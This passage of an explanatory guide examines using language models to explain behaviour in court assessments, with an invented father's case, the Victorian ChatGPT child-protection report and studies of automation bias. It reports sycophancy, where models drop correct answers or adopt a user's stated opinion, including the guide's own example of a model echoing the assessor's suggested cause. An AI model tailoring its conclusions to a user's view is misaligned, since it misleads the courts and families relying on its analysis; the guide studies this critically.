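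Asking about every pair also gives the model many chances to be wrong. With two factors under each of the four headings, there are 48 questions. If 40 of those pairs have no real connection and the model wrongly answers "true" for one in ten of them, the graph will contain about four false arrows. The experts generally found the extra arrows plausible, and Gupta and colleagues count them as an advantage because the model may have found connections that the clinicians missed. Some may well be real, but almost any two misfortunes in one person's life can seem connected, so plausibility does little to separate real arrows from false ones.

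The graphs also didn't show the order of events, which clinicians often use to decide what caused what. If Mr K's row with the social worker came after his first three absences, it can't have caused them, and may have been about them. A graph without dates could show the row as a cause of all five absences. The model also listed some factors twice in different words, such as "increased stress" and "stress increasing", which could make one cause look like two.

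### Similarity to clinicians is not accuracy

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model did about as well as one clinician when another clinician was the judge. This fairly describes their overall result, but we can't tell from it how often the model or the clinician was right.

Suppose that we somehow knew why 100 fathers had missed their visits. The main cause was shift work for 60 of them and avoidant attachment for the other 40. A clinician who tends to favour attachment gives it as the cause for 80 fathers, including all 40 for whom it is correct, and names shift work for the other 20. Now compare two models with this clinician:

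| | Agrees with the clinician | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers "attachment" | 80% | 40% |
| Model that always finds the real cause | 60% | 100% |

A researcher who had only the clinician's answers would choose the worse model. The figures are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever experts share a mistaken habit and models are judged against their answers.

The clinicians and the model also worked from the same conversations, so if a patient sincerely but wrongly blamed his drinking on his divorce, both graphs would probably contain the same mistake. This matters more in court reports, where the person assessed may have good reasons to prefer one explanation.

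Newer models would almost certainly do better than most of the models in these studies. They would probably leave out less of the history, repeat themselves less and keep events in order. But comparing them with clinicians can't show how much better they are at finding causes. If two clinicians' graphs have a similarity of only 0.45, a model that identified every cause correctly could still get a low score against both.

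### Using a model to suggest hypotheses

None of these researchers checked whether the causes in a formulation were the real ones. The evidence does support the more modest use of asking a model for explanations the assessor hasn't thought of. A hypothesis only needs to be plausible enough to be worth checking, and the raters were roughly scoring plausibility. The psychologist who scored Yokotani's 125 texts thought the versions with research findings could help even experienced colleagues avoid leaving things out.

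Models and clinicians may also emphasise different factors. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the clinicians linked presenting problems most strongly to perpetuating factors, which a therapist can often do something about. The model put relatively more weight on precipitating factors, the events just before the problem. Precipitating factors are often the better place to start when explaining a single event, such as why Mr K missed a particular Saturday.

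The assessor should fill in the five headings before she looks at the model's version. Flinn and colleagues suggest that clinicians disagree about inferences partly because of mental shortcuts such as anchoring, or sticking too closely to the first idea they meet. If the assessor's first idea comes from the model, her later agreement with it is hardly independent support.

She can then ask the model for more entries under each heading, with the passage in the file that suggests each one and a fact that would count against it. For Mr K, it might suggest that he can't afford the journey in the week before payday, or that he hates having staff watch him with his daughter. His file doesn't mention either, so she would add them to the formulation as questions for the interview.

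## Testing the explanation against its rivals

The assessor now has several plausible reasons for Mr K's absences, some of them suggested by a model. To choose between them, she needs to know how much plausibility alone proves. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that it proves much less than many researchers assume. The paper is about psychology research in which models explain people's choices, but the argument applies equally to a draft about Mr K.

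### Predicting a choice, giving a reason for it and explaining it

Wang's argument has four steps:

1. Predicting what someone will choose, giving a plausible reason for the choice and explaining the choice are separate claims.
2. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a system can succeed at a weaker claim and fail at a stronger one.
3. The evidence that researchers usually offer supports prediction or plausible reasons.
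4. Language models therefore shouldn't yet get credit for explaining people's decisions.

For Mr K, the claims might look like this:

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | He will miss about half of his next ten visits. | He misses about half of them. |
| Rationale | He may stay away because closeness frightens him. | Clinicians who read the file find this plausible. |
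| Explanation | He missed these five visits because closeness frightened him. | A finding that would have been different if something else had kept him away. |

The second step is easy to accept. If a language model added a fluent paragraph of psychology to each forecast from the attendance formula in the earlier example, the combined system would predict well, but it still wouldn't have identified a cause.

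The third step depends on what researchers have done. Some have trained models on the results of psychology experiments, and these models can predict people's choices very well. Others have asked readers to rate the reasons that models give. Wang thinks the strongest evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Zhu and colleagues trained a model to write out its reasoning about how people choose between gambles, and rewarded it for predicting the choices. This ties the reasoning to what people did. But a passage about fear of loss could help a model predict correctly even if people chose for some other reason. Even if the passage accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, it may not describe how the person decided.

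Wang would credit a model with an explanation if researchers stated exactly what the explanation is about, showed that a system that merely writes plausible reasons would fail the same test, used evidence that depends on whether the explanation is true, and claimed no more than they tested. For example, suppose a man refuses a bet because, according to the model, losses matter more to him than gains. Researchers could reword the bet so that the same final sums all appear as gains. If he now accepts, that supports the model's explanation over a general dislike of risk, which would lead him to refuse both versions.

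Wang sets no numerical threshold, arguing that different explanations need different tests. This is reasonable, but without a threshold a critic can always ask for more evidence.

### Human assessors seldom meet this standard either

One reply to Wang is that accurate prediction is a scientific achievement in itself. Wang agrees, and objects only to describing a prediction as an explanation. Another reply is that a reason counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand a decision, challenge it or act on it, which may be enough for therapy but not for a court.

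The most serious reply for our purposes is that people don't meet the standard either. In a 2005 experiment that Wang cites, Johansson and colleagues secretly switched the results of participants' choices, and participants gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. If a model's account of Mr K is only a rationale, then many of the expert accounts that courts have accepted are only rationales too.

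Wang answers that psychologists already treat people's own accounts as data to check, so the comparison is a reason for caution about both. This is right, but it means that a barrister who attacks a report because a model drafted its explanation should expect the same questions about her own expert's report. However, a human assessor can more easily collect the missing evidence.

### How first impressions survive

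Once assessors have an explanation, they often don't collect the evidence that would test it against its rivals. *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work* (Munro, 1999) analysed 45 reports of British child-abuse inquiries published between 1973 and 1994. The most persistent criticism in the reports was that professionals were slow to revise their judgements, though a quarter of the reports criticised nobody and 42% cleared or praised the social workers.

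In 14 of the cases, professionals had investigated an allegation and found little or no risk. More allegations followed in all 14, and professionals investigated these poorly. The inquiries mostly accepted the first assessment and criticised the failure to look again. For example, Leanne White's social worker looked into a first report of abuse and found no grounds for concern. When two other sets of neighbours reported abuse, she ignored them.

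Professionals were sceptical mainly of evidence that contradicted their existing view. Munro found ten cases in which the inquiries discussed what children had told social workers. In seven, the children denied abuse or supported their parents' account of an injury, and the social workers believed all of them. The inquiries concluded that six of the seven had been lying. In the other three cases, the children truthfully said they were being abused, and the social workers didn't believe them.

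The same habit can lead professionals to see too much risk. Two of the inquiries, in Cleveland and Orkney, concerned large numbers of children taken from their homes on suspicion of sexual abuse. Both reports strongly criticised professionals for being overconfident in their first assessments.

Most of these inquiries followed a child's death and were written by people who knew how the case had ended, so they can't be used to estimate how often first impressions were right. Professionals whose first assessment was accurate generally did good work afterwards. But Munro also cites a study of 120 case conferences in which later reviews usually endorsed the first assessment even when it was poor, so the problem isn't confined to cases that ended in tragedy.

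In a 1980 experiment, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the best way to reduce people's overconfidence was to have them think of reasons why they might be wrong. Munro recommends this exercise. People find it easier to think of facts that fit a belief than facts that refute it, so Munro suggests building a case for the opposite view. For example, a social worker who finds a family pleasant would ask herself how she could argue that the children are at risk.

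Professionals find it hard to test an explanation against its rivals, partly because they have to consider that they may have left a child in danger or broken up a family for no reason. A language model can draft the opposing case in seconds, but it may also have supplied the first impression.

### The doll in the Victorian court report

In the Victorian child-protection case, the report included the key fact but with the wrong meaning. The details come from *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024 by the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC).

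The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had already removed the child under interim orders. In about September 2023, a child-protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report on the risks to the child, for the court to use in deciding what should happen next.

The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later presented the same doll as a notable strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" that supported the child's development.

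The worker's team manager signed off the report, and it went to court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department responsible for child protection read it and suspected that ChatGPT had written parts of it. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one.

The doll was the worst of several problems. The report referred to sexual violence as "alleged misconduct" and described the adults' parenting as caring and supportive. Some of its language was too elaborate for a court report, and some was so simple that it played down the possible long-term effects on the child. It also contained American spellings and sentences that made no sense. The department told OVIC that understating the harm could have led child-protection staff to do too little. However, neither the department nor the court changed any decision because of the report.

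Someone who checked the word "toys" against the file would have found a real doll. To catch the error, they would have had to read what the file recorded about the doll, or notice that the report listed the doll as both a danger and a strength.

OVIC concluded that ChatGPT had failed to understand the context. That is likely, but the department had no way to see what the worker had typed, so the exact cause is unknown. The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to turn bullet points into paragraphs, but denied entering personal information. OVIC found it more likely than not that the worker had entered names. The report's format may also have contributed, because these reports include a section on the family's strengths, and a model asked to write one will probably present whatever it is given as a strength. A current model with the whole file would be much more likely to connect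 the two passages about the doll, but no model could do so if it received only a bullet point about toys.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in the documents of 100. This is a rough figure, because reviewers often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor practice. None of the other documents understated risk as seriously. Across the department, nearly 900 employees, or almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The logs didn't show what they had used it for, and ten replied when the department emailed them to ask.

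OVIC found serious breaches of two privacy principles, one about the accuracy of personal information and one about its security. It ordered the department to:

- tell child-protection staff not to use such tools in their work
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly
- scan regularly for similar tools and block those too
- prevent the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot
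- notify OVIC as each measure took effect
- report four times on how well the measures were working

The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026. The department accepted the breaches but called the case an isolated incident. It also argued that OVIC had not found any staff using AI to write content for sensitive work. OVIC rejected this because the court report was an example of such use.

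That period has ended, but the regulator's general advice is still strict. The June update to OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) states that public bodies should not use publicly available tools to "undertake assessments" that may have consequences for individuals.

### What a suspicion in the prompt does to the answer

An assessor's wording can also influence a model's explanation, because models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises earlier findings that asking "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer, and that a user's opinion can override the model's answer whether or not the user claims expertise. In those findings, "I think the answer is X" had a stronger effect than attributing the same opinion to someone else.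 *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy was much higher when the user's message was not phrased as a question. So "I think Mr K has an avoidant attachment style" is a riskier prompt than "Why might Mr K have missed visits?"

The facts an assessor includes can have a large effect too. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. In an earlier study, 201 people had read the story and written why they thought he acted as he did. Wu and Shi gave it to Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, and collected 100 answers for each version of the ending:

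| Who answered | Answers naming a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5% to 16.3% |
| Gemma | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma, after an added sentence about a grudge | 55% to 93% |
| Gemma, after an added sentence about moving an armchair | 0% to 7% |

Adding one sentence about a grudge made hostility a common explanation, when it had almost never appeared before. Nobody gave that sentence to people, so we don't know whether they would have changed their answers as much. But Mr K's file contains a similar sentence, about the angry exchange with a social worker. An assessor can easily test how much it affects the model's explanation by deleting it from a copy of the file and asking the model again.

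In a related story about a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud, four Claude models from 2026 also attributed kinder motives to the doctor than people did. This might help to explain the generous descriptions of the parents in the Victorian report, though that draft came from a much older system. However, when the employee in the first story kept quiet, all of Gemma's answers named self-interest, compared with 81% of people's. Like the employee, Mr K failed to do what others expected of him.

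A model can also agree with people about whether someone behaved well but disagree about the person's motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave the story about the doctor to five models. The models' rankings of the doctor's character across the different endings broadly matched people's. But people thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no keener to help others than one who kept quiet, while every model rated the one who reported it as keener. An assessor's agreement with a model's overall view of Mr K therefore doesn't support the model's reasons for that view.

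An explanation that relies on character or attachment also tends to imply more blame than one that relies on a work rota. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame someone in a story deserved, on a four-step scale from none to high. They kept only the 86.8% of questions on which two human experts had agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the experts' answer 58% of the time.

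Yu and colleagues also altered the internal workings of five small models to see which considerations affected their judgements. Strengthening or weakening the signals for intention and obligation usually changed the judgement as theories of human blame predict. Changing the signal for whether the person could have prevented the outcome had the least consistent effect. If larger models are similar, which nobody has shown, they might give too much weight to Mr K's duty to attend and too little to whether he could realistically do so after a night's work.

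*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) found biases in how three open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, attributed people's behaviour to personal or situational causes. Adding the context and goal of each social media message reduced the bias. An assessor could do something similar by giving the model the person's rota and journey as well as their life history.

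### Four tests on Mr K's file

Four simple tests can show how much a model's explanation depends on the evidence. They involve giving a model a real family's file dozens of times, so the assessor needs a system her employer has approved for such material. She should also start a new conversation for each request, because earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones. All the results below are invented.

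In the first test, the assessor asks the model for the best case for each rival cause, with page references, and then for the facts that cause doesn't explain. Besides attachment and shift work, the assessor includes ambivalence, the possibility that Mr K both wants to see his daughter and dreads it.

| Cause | Best case from the file | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidant attachment | He was neglected as a child and has clashed with a professional. | He came to four of the five visits that didn't follow a night shift. |
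| Night shifts | He missed four of the five visits that followed one. | He also missed a visit that didn't follow one. |
| Ambivalence | He came to half the visits and has been depressed in the past. | The absences mostly follow night shifts, unless he chose those shifts. |

A good model will make all three cases sound persuasive, so the assessor should pay more attention to the last column than to the quality of the writing. This test follows Munro's advice, but it may not change an assessor's mind. In the experiment by Otzipka and Volbert described earlier, a structured method for comparing hypotheses made no significant difference.

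For the second test, the assessor reverses the outcome. In a copy of the file, she changes the record to show that Mr K attended every visit, removes all other references to absences and asks the model why he was so reliable. It writes that he is determined to be there for his daughter because he was neglected himself. The model has now used the same childhood to explain both five absences and perfect attendance. Neglect could still have played a part, but an explanation that fits either outcome gives the court no reason to think that neglect caused the absences. Wang similarly suggests that researchers swap the outcome and see whether the explanation still fits.

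A stricter version of the test still has Mr K miss five visits, but four of them are now among the five that didn't follow a night shift. The paragraph about attachment could stay the same, because it doesn't depend on which visits he missed. The night-shift explanation should disappear. If the model still gives it, the model isn't using the rota properly.

The third test is to repeat the original request 20 times. In an invented example from OVIC's guidance, a teacher dislikes the tone of an AI-written email about a pupil, generates it again and gets a different opinion of the pupil. The assessor should choose the categories for sorting the answers before she reads them. Wu and Shi had a model sort written answers into preset categories, and its results for the human answers closely matched the original researchers' (a correlation of 0.91), so she could probably leave the sorting to a model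 and check a few answers herself.

Suppose that 11 runs name attachment as the main cause, 5 name shift work and 4 name ambivalence. Twenty runs make 190 possible pairs. The two runs in a pair agree in 55 of the attachment pairs, 10 of the shift-work pairs and 6 of the ambivalence pairs, so the chance that two random runs agree is:

(55 + 10 + 6) / 190 = 37%

An assessor who had asked only once would probably have received the attachment explanation, with no sign that nearly half the other runs would have given something else. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, and the share naming attachment in a much larger number of runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

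The figure of 11 out of 20 measures how often the model produces the attachment explanation from this file and this request. It would be a serious mistake to read it as a 55% chance that attachment was the cause, a probability that would just meet the civil standard of proof.

The fourth test changes the suggested answer. *BASIL* (2025) provides a useful design, in which researchers ask a model for a probability without mentioning any opinion, then add a third party's belief, and then the user's own. *SyPS* (2026) varies the tone as well, with versions that include a neutral request and one that begins by saying the user is hurt and overwhelmed. The assessor can run a simpler version, with 20 runs for each wording:

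| What the assessor adds to the request | Attachment | Night shifts | Ambivalence | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 5 | 4 | 37% |
| "I think it's his attachment style." | 18 | 1 | 1 | 81% |
| "I think it's his night shifts." | 4 | 14 | 2 | 52% |

The most common answer follows the assessor's suggestion. Her opinion adds no evidence here, because she has read only the same pages as the model. A model could reasonably take her opinion into account if she had met Mr K and learned something that wasn't in the file.

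The last column also illustrates why agreement between runs doesn't establish accuracy. Suggesting attachment raised agreement from 37% to 81%, although nobody had learned anything new about Mr K. An assessor could often raise it to almost 100% by turning off the randomness in the software, without making the answer any more likely to be true.

Poor results on these tests are a good reason to drop an explanation or present it as one of several. But an explanation can pass all four tests and still be wrong, because they all use the same file. The assessor also needs evidence from outside the file, such as Mr K's own account and the date his employer fixed the rota.

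If the court can wait, the contact centre could also move the next six visits to late afternoon so that Mr K can sleep first. If night shifts were the main problem, he should miss about one of the six, because he missed one in five visits that didn't follow a shift. If the shifts made no difference, he should miss about three. Six visits are too few to settle the question, and he might attend more because someone had taken his difficulties seriously. But the two explanations predict different results, so the assessor would learn something about the cause that she couldn't learn by analysing the file further.

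## Writing the report and checking the draft

If the court can't wait for the contact centre to try later visits, the assessor has to write up what she already has: a corrected count, a rota and several rival explanations. These will help the judge only if the report explains how they led to her opinion. Long before they had language models, experienced professionals often failed to explain this.

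### What goes wrong in reports written by people

The American Board of Forensic Psychology certifies specialists. Candidates submit reports from their own practice, and senior psychologists review them. Grisso (2010), in *Guidance for Improving Forensic Reports*, went through the reviewers' criticisms of all 62 reports that the board turned down between January 2007 and June 2009. These were the ten most common faults:

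| Fault | Share of the 62 reports | Likely effect of using a model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions without sufficient explanation | 56% | Can hide it |
| Legal question missing or unclear | 53% | Reduces it if the assessor supplies the question |
| Poor organisation | 36% | Reduces it |
| Irrelevant facts or opinions | 31% | Could go either way |
| Other explanations ignored | 30% | Can hide it |
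| Too little information | 28% | Can hide it |
| Facts and interpretation mixed | 26% | Can hide it |
| Reliance on a single source | 22% | Can hide it |
| Jargon, biased or pejorative language | 19% | Reduces the jargon |
| Misuse of psychological tests | 15% | Little, unless the assessor asks for a check |

Grisso wrote before language models could draft reports, so the last column is an inference from how models behave. The percentages describe only reports that the board had rejected, and they measure how often reviewers raised a fault, not how serious it was. The 36 writers were experienced, since candidates needed at least four years of forensic practice.

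The most common fault was giving an opinion without the facts or reasoning behind it. Grisso cites four earlier studies of forensic reports that found the same fault. He recommends putting the evidence beside the opinion and explaining how the two connect. For example, an examiner who thinks a man is faking a low IQ could add that the man functions well at work.

A model's draft will rarely seem to lack reasons, because a model can generate a reason for any opinion. That makes it harder to notice when the assessor has no reason of her own. A barrister who reads an opinion without reasons will probably ask for them, but may mistake a fluent paragraph about childhood neglect for the assessor's reasoning.

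A model can also mix facts with interpretation even when its headings are tidy. Under "Background", it might write that Mr K "disengaged from contact in March" when the record shows only that he did not attend. "Disengaged" adds a motive. Clinicians do this too, as the symptom ratings collected by Lenz and colleagues showed. To look for such words, a checker can read the background section alone and underline every verb or adjective that implies a reason.

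Poor instructions sometimes cause a report's faults. Heather Payne, who chaired the Family Justice Council's experts committee, blamed much unsatisfactory expert evidence on poor letters from solicitors, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Research claims 20% of psychologist expert witnesses in family courts "inadequately qualified"*. A request to a language model can be poor in the same way. If the assessor types "write up this file" instead of the court's exact question, the model has to infer what the report is for.

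Payne was responding to *Evaluating Expert Witness Psychological Reports* (Ireland, 2012), the best-known English study of such reports. Jane Ireland, a forensic psychologist, collected 126 psychological reports from three family courts, and four raters judged them against the rules for expert evidence in civil cases and the *Daubert* criteria. They rated two thirds poor or very poor. About a fifth of the experts didn't appear qualified, judging by their CVs.

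According to Pink Tape's *Experts upon Experts* (2012), a post by a family barrister, raters found problems in 53 of the reports (42%) with how the final opinion was linked to the rest of the report. One expert had suggested that a mother's angry behaviour stemmed from a sexual assault that had not been proved. In some of the weaker reports, assistants had compiled the case background or even interviewed parents. Ireland recommended that the letter of instruction state whether the expert must do all the work personally. The same question now arises when an assessor uses a language model to write the background section.

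The study drew heavy criticism. Pink Tape agreed that report quality varied, but pointed out that family courts had their own, more detailed rules on experts, and that many court files contain no proper CV. Allam and Westmacott (2012) noted in *Falling short* that the Family Justice Council had part-funded the research but declined to publish it. The Transparency Project lists the disciplinary charges Ireland later faced, which included that the raters came from too narrow a professional background, that they did not rate blind, and that nobody had independently validated their quality scale. The tribunal dismissed all the charges in 2016, but this doesn't settle whether the method was sound.

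Marais (2018), in *Judging Psycholegal Reporting in Civil Court Proceedings in the Eastern Cape*, adapted the same scale for 20 South African reports and rated two thirds of them good or very good. So Ireland's main figure is a poor guide to the quality of psychological reports in general. But Marais also found that the basis for opinions was often unclear, the weakness Grisso's reviewers raised most often.

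### Sentences that would fit almost anyone

Pink Tape also criticised experts whose reports repeated the same stock paragraphs of general psychology. These paragraphs can be hard to spot because general statements often feel personal to the reader.

In 1948 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later he gave each of them the same written sketch as a description of their personality, taken mostly from an astrology book. It said, for example, that the reader wanted to be liked and tended to be self-critical. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Meehl later popularised the name "Barnum effect" for this, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

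Language models probably produce many Barnum statements, because they learn from large numbers of similar reports and tend to generate what is typical of them. Readers' approval won't reveal the problem. In *GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective*, a pilot study with ten clients, psychiatrists typically rated the model's account of matters such as parental influence as similar to their own. The researchers also surveyed the clients' satisfaction, but people can be satisfied with a generic description, as Forer's students were. A stricter test would give each client their own report and someone else's, and ask which is theirs.

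An assessor can check each sentence by asking whether it would fit most people referred for this assessment. For Mr K, that means fathers whose visits a court supervises. Suppose the model has expanded its draft about him:

| Sentence | Fits most of these fathers? | What would make it about Mr K |
|---|---|---|
| "He finds it hard to trust professionals." | Yes, since professionals are judging them | What he said to the social worker, and what led to it |
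| "His early experiences affect how he relates to others." | Yes, and most other people | An example from a visit with his daughter |
| "He loves his daughter but finds contact emotionally demanding." | Yes | His own account of a particular visit |
| "He missed four of the five visits that followed a night shift." | No | Nothing more |

The first three sentences may all be true. But if they are as likely to be true of fathers who attend as of fathers who stay away, their likelihood ratio is 1, and they add no evidence about why Mr K stayed away.

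General statements can still serve as background if the report presents them as research about fathers in general. Specific statements can also be wrong. For example, "He stays away because his daughter looks like his mother" would fit very few fathers, but nothing in the file supports it.

An employer can use five old cases to test whether a tool gives generic explanations. Someone asks the model to explain the behaviour in each case, removes the names, dates and counts, and asks a colleague who knows the files to match each paragraph to its case. If she guessed, she would get one right on average. If she does little better than that, the explanations are generic.

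### Reports by a model and by psychologists

The most direct comparison of whole reports is now mainly of historical interest. Lockwood, Farmer and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Machine*, used mock test results for four children, with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, intellectual disability, depression and anxiety. Psychologists and GPT-4 wrote reports from the same data, and 249 licensed psychologists rated them. NovoPsych's *Are AI Psychological and Psychiatric Reports Accurate?* adds that each rater read one report of each kind without knowing which was which, and gives more detailed results:

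| | Psychologists' reports | GPT-4's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Summary rated average or better | 65% | 52% |
| Recommendations rated average or better | 55% | 73% |
| Rater comfortable signing it | 49.6% | 43.1% |
| Preferred overall | 49% | 36% |
| Time to write | 2.5 hours | 91.5 seconds |

The raters also thought the psychologists' reports were slightly better written and organised. This is evidence against the idea that a model's draft reduces faults in writing and organisation, at least for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models write much better, and they would probably help a disorganised writer more than a good one. The raters, who were psychologists themselves, scored six qualities of the reports, but not whether the statements in them were true.

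Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, recorded six simulated psychiatric interviews and checked reports by a GPT-4 tool and by the interviewers against the recordings, item by item. The interviewers' reports were right on 94% of items and the tool's on 78%. One error came from the transcript, which left out two letters when a patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration, so he appeared to have failed.

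Newer studies of ordinary medical notes conflict. NovoPsych cites a 2026 Australian study in which three doctors, rating blind, judged notes by four commercial AI scribes to be at least as good as human notes, and more accurate. Hudon cites another 2026 study in which AI notes scored below human ones in all five test cases. Neither study involved explaining a person's behaviour to a court.

### Does a professional's review repair the draft?

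Most professionals who draft with a model edit the text. *AI in psychoeducational assessment* (Farmer et al., 2025) surveyed 100 school psychologists who used AI at work. Of the 45 who used it for reports, none had it write a whole report, and 94% edited the output. They saved an average of 6.3 hours a week. But people can miss things when they edit, and one expert's reports still contained the AI tool's own comments.

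Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

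| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, with the image in front of them, were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures compare accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the same people would have done unaided.

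Studies with language models suggest the same. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a leading language model swayed physicians' diagnostic reasoning even when the model was wrong. The paper also describes a less visible error, in which professionals fail to do something because the system didn't prompt them. For example, an assessor might never ask Mr K about his working hours because the draft didn't mention them. Training seems to offer some protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with about 20 radiology residents, more advanced trainees were much less susceptible to the model's influence.

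An assessor may be in a worse position than a radiologist. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. A model's draft consists largely of causal explanations, which are very hard to check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is about pathologists, identifies time pressure as another influence on deference, and many assessors draft with a model because they are short of time.

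In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world randomised trial, the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. However, the notes would also have been similar if the chatbot's assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

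Whether a reviewed draft is better than an unaided report also depends on how often the model is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice raised the chance (probably the odds) of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were alone.

Suppose that an assessor working alone names the right cause in 60 cases out of 100. With a correct draft in front of her she is right 80% of the time, and with a wrong draft 30%. (These figures are invented.) If the model is right in a proportion p of cases, her overall accuracy is:

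80% × p + 30% × (1 − p)

Her accuracy is 60% when p, the proportion of cases the model gets right, is 0.6. A model that is right 70% of the time would raise her accuracy to 65%, and one that is right half the time would lower it to 55%, even though she reviews every draft. Researchers can estimate p for diagnoses, but nobody has measured it for the causes of one person's behaviour.

An employer can measure how well its own staff review drafts. Hudon recommends testing any tool on historical or mock files before using it on real reports, and counting its omissions and confabulations. A manager can use the same mock files to test reviewers by planting, for example, ten errors in a set of drafts, including two or three wrong explanations. If staff find only six, their review is a considerably weaker safeguard than it seems.

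### Who should write the reasoning

To avoid these problems, Hudon recommends that experts use AI to support their work on a report but write the reasoning themselves. The model could do the indexing, the chronology and other work that someone can check against the file, and it could polish the wording once the expert has formed an opinion. Hudon finds it much harder to justify using AI to propose causes or judge whether someone is credible. Hudon reports that the Academy of Experts, a professional body, takes a similar view in its 2026 guidance, which treats AI-generated analysis or opinion as an extreme risk.

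Hudon admits that there is little direct research on forensic reports, and that some of his recommendations are inferences from neighbouring fields.

NovoPsych argues for supervised drafting, in which a model writes the report and a qualified professional corrects and signs it. The company sells a tool that does this, so it has a financial interest, but its argument deserves attention. Lockwood and colleagues tested unedited reports from an old model, and raters still did not rate them far below psychologists' reports. NovoPsych expects that, after review by a skilled clinician, such reports would be at least as good as those clinicians write unaided. It also argues that a model has less room to invent things when it works from test scores instead of a conversation.

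Over half of the rejected reports Grisso studied contained opinions without enough explanation, so writing without a model does not guarantee good reasoning. If drafting with a model saves an assessor six hours a week, she could spend some of that time interviewing Mr K, which would probably improve the report more than careful wording would.

NovoPsych acknowledges that nobody has yet published a comparison of clinician-reviewed AI reports with unassisted ones, which would settle the matter. Test scores also help less with finding causes than with describing a person. A questionnaire could accurately show that Mr K is mildly depressed, but the assessor still wouldn't know why he missed a particular Saturday.

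Both sides want a professional to check everything. They disagree mainly about whether checking an explanation is as good as working it out oneself. Experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that it is, especially when the explanation is hard to verify. Hudon's division of labour is therefore safer for causal accounts. Supervised drafting seems reasonable for the other parts of a report, such as the list of documents or the description of how the assessment was done.

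The division is hard to keep to because causal explanations also get into the parts that a model is supposed to handle. The chronology affects which causes the assessor notices, and recommendations often assume a cause. If a model writes "Mr K should complete attachment-focused therapy", the recommendation assumes that attachment problems help explain his absences. Two thirds of the report writers surveyed by Farmer and colleagues used AI to generate recommendations. Recommendations were also the part of GPT-4's reports that Lockwood's raters liked best. For each recommendation, an assessor should ask what would have to be true about the person for it to make sense, and whether the report has established that.

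### A faulty paragraph and a corrected one

Suppose the assessor asks the model to improve its draft about Mr K by giving reasons and considering alternatives. It could easily produce this:

> Mr K has missed 7 of 12 contact visits, reflecting an avoidant attachment style rooted in childhood neglect. He finds closeness difficult and withdraws when others make emotional demands on him, as his hostility towards professionals also shows. Work commitments were considered but do not account for the overall pattern. Without attachment-focused therapy, he is likely to remain unable to prioritise his daughter's needs.

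This version is clear and well organised, gives reasons and mentions an alternative, so it appears to answer several of the criticisms on Grisso's list. But the count is still wrong, and the word "reflecting" presents an inference as part of the attendance record. The "hostility towards professionals" is one angry exchange with one social worker, and the sentence about closeness would fit many of the fathers at the centre.

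The sentence about work is the most misleading, because "were considered" leaves out who considered them. Nobody had compared the absences with the rota, and that comparison supports the opposite conclusion. The last sentence adds a forecast and a recommendation that both depend on an attachment style nobody has assessed.

If the assessor hasn't yet been able to interview Mr K, she could write this instead:

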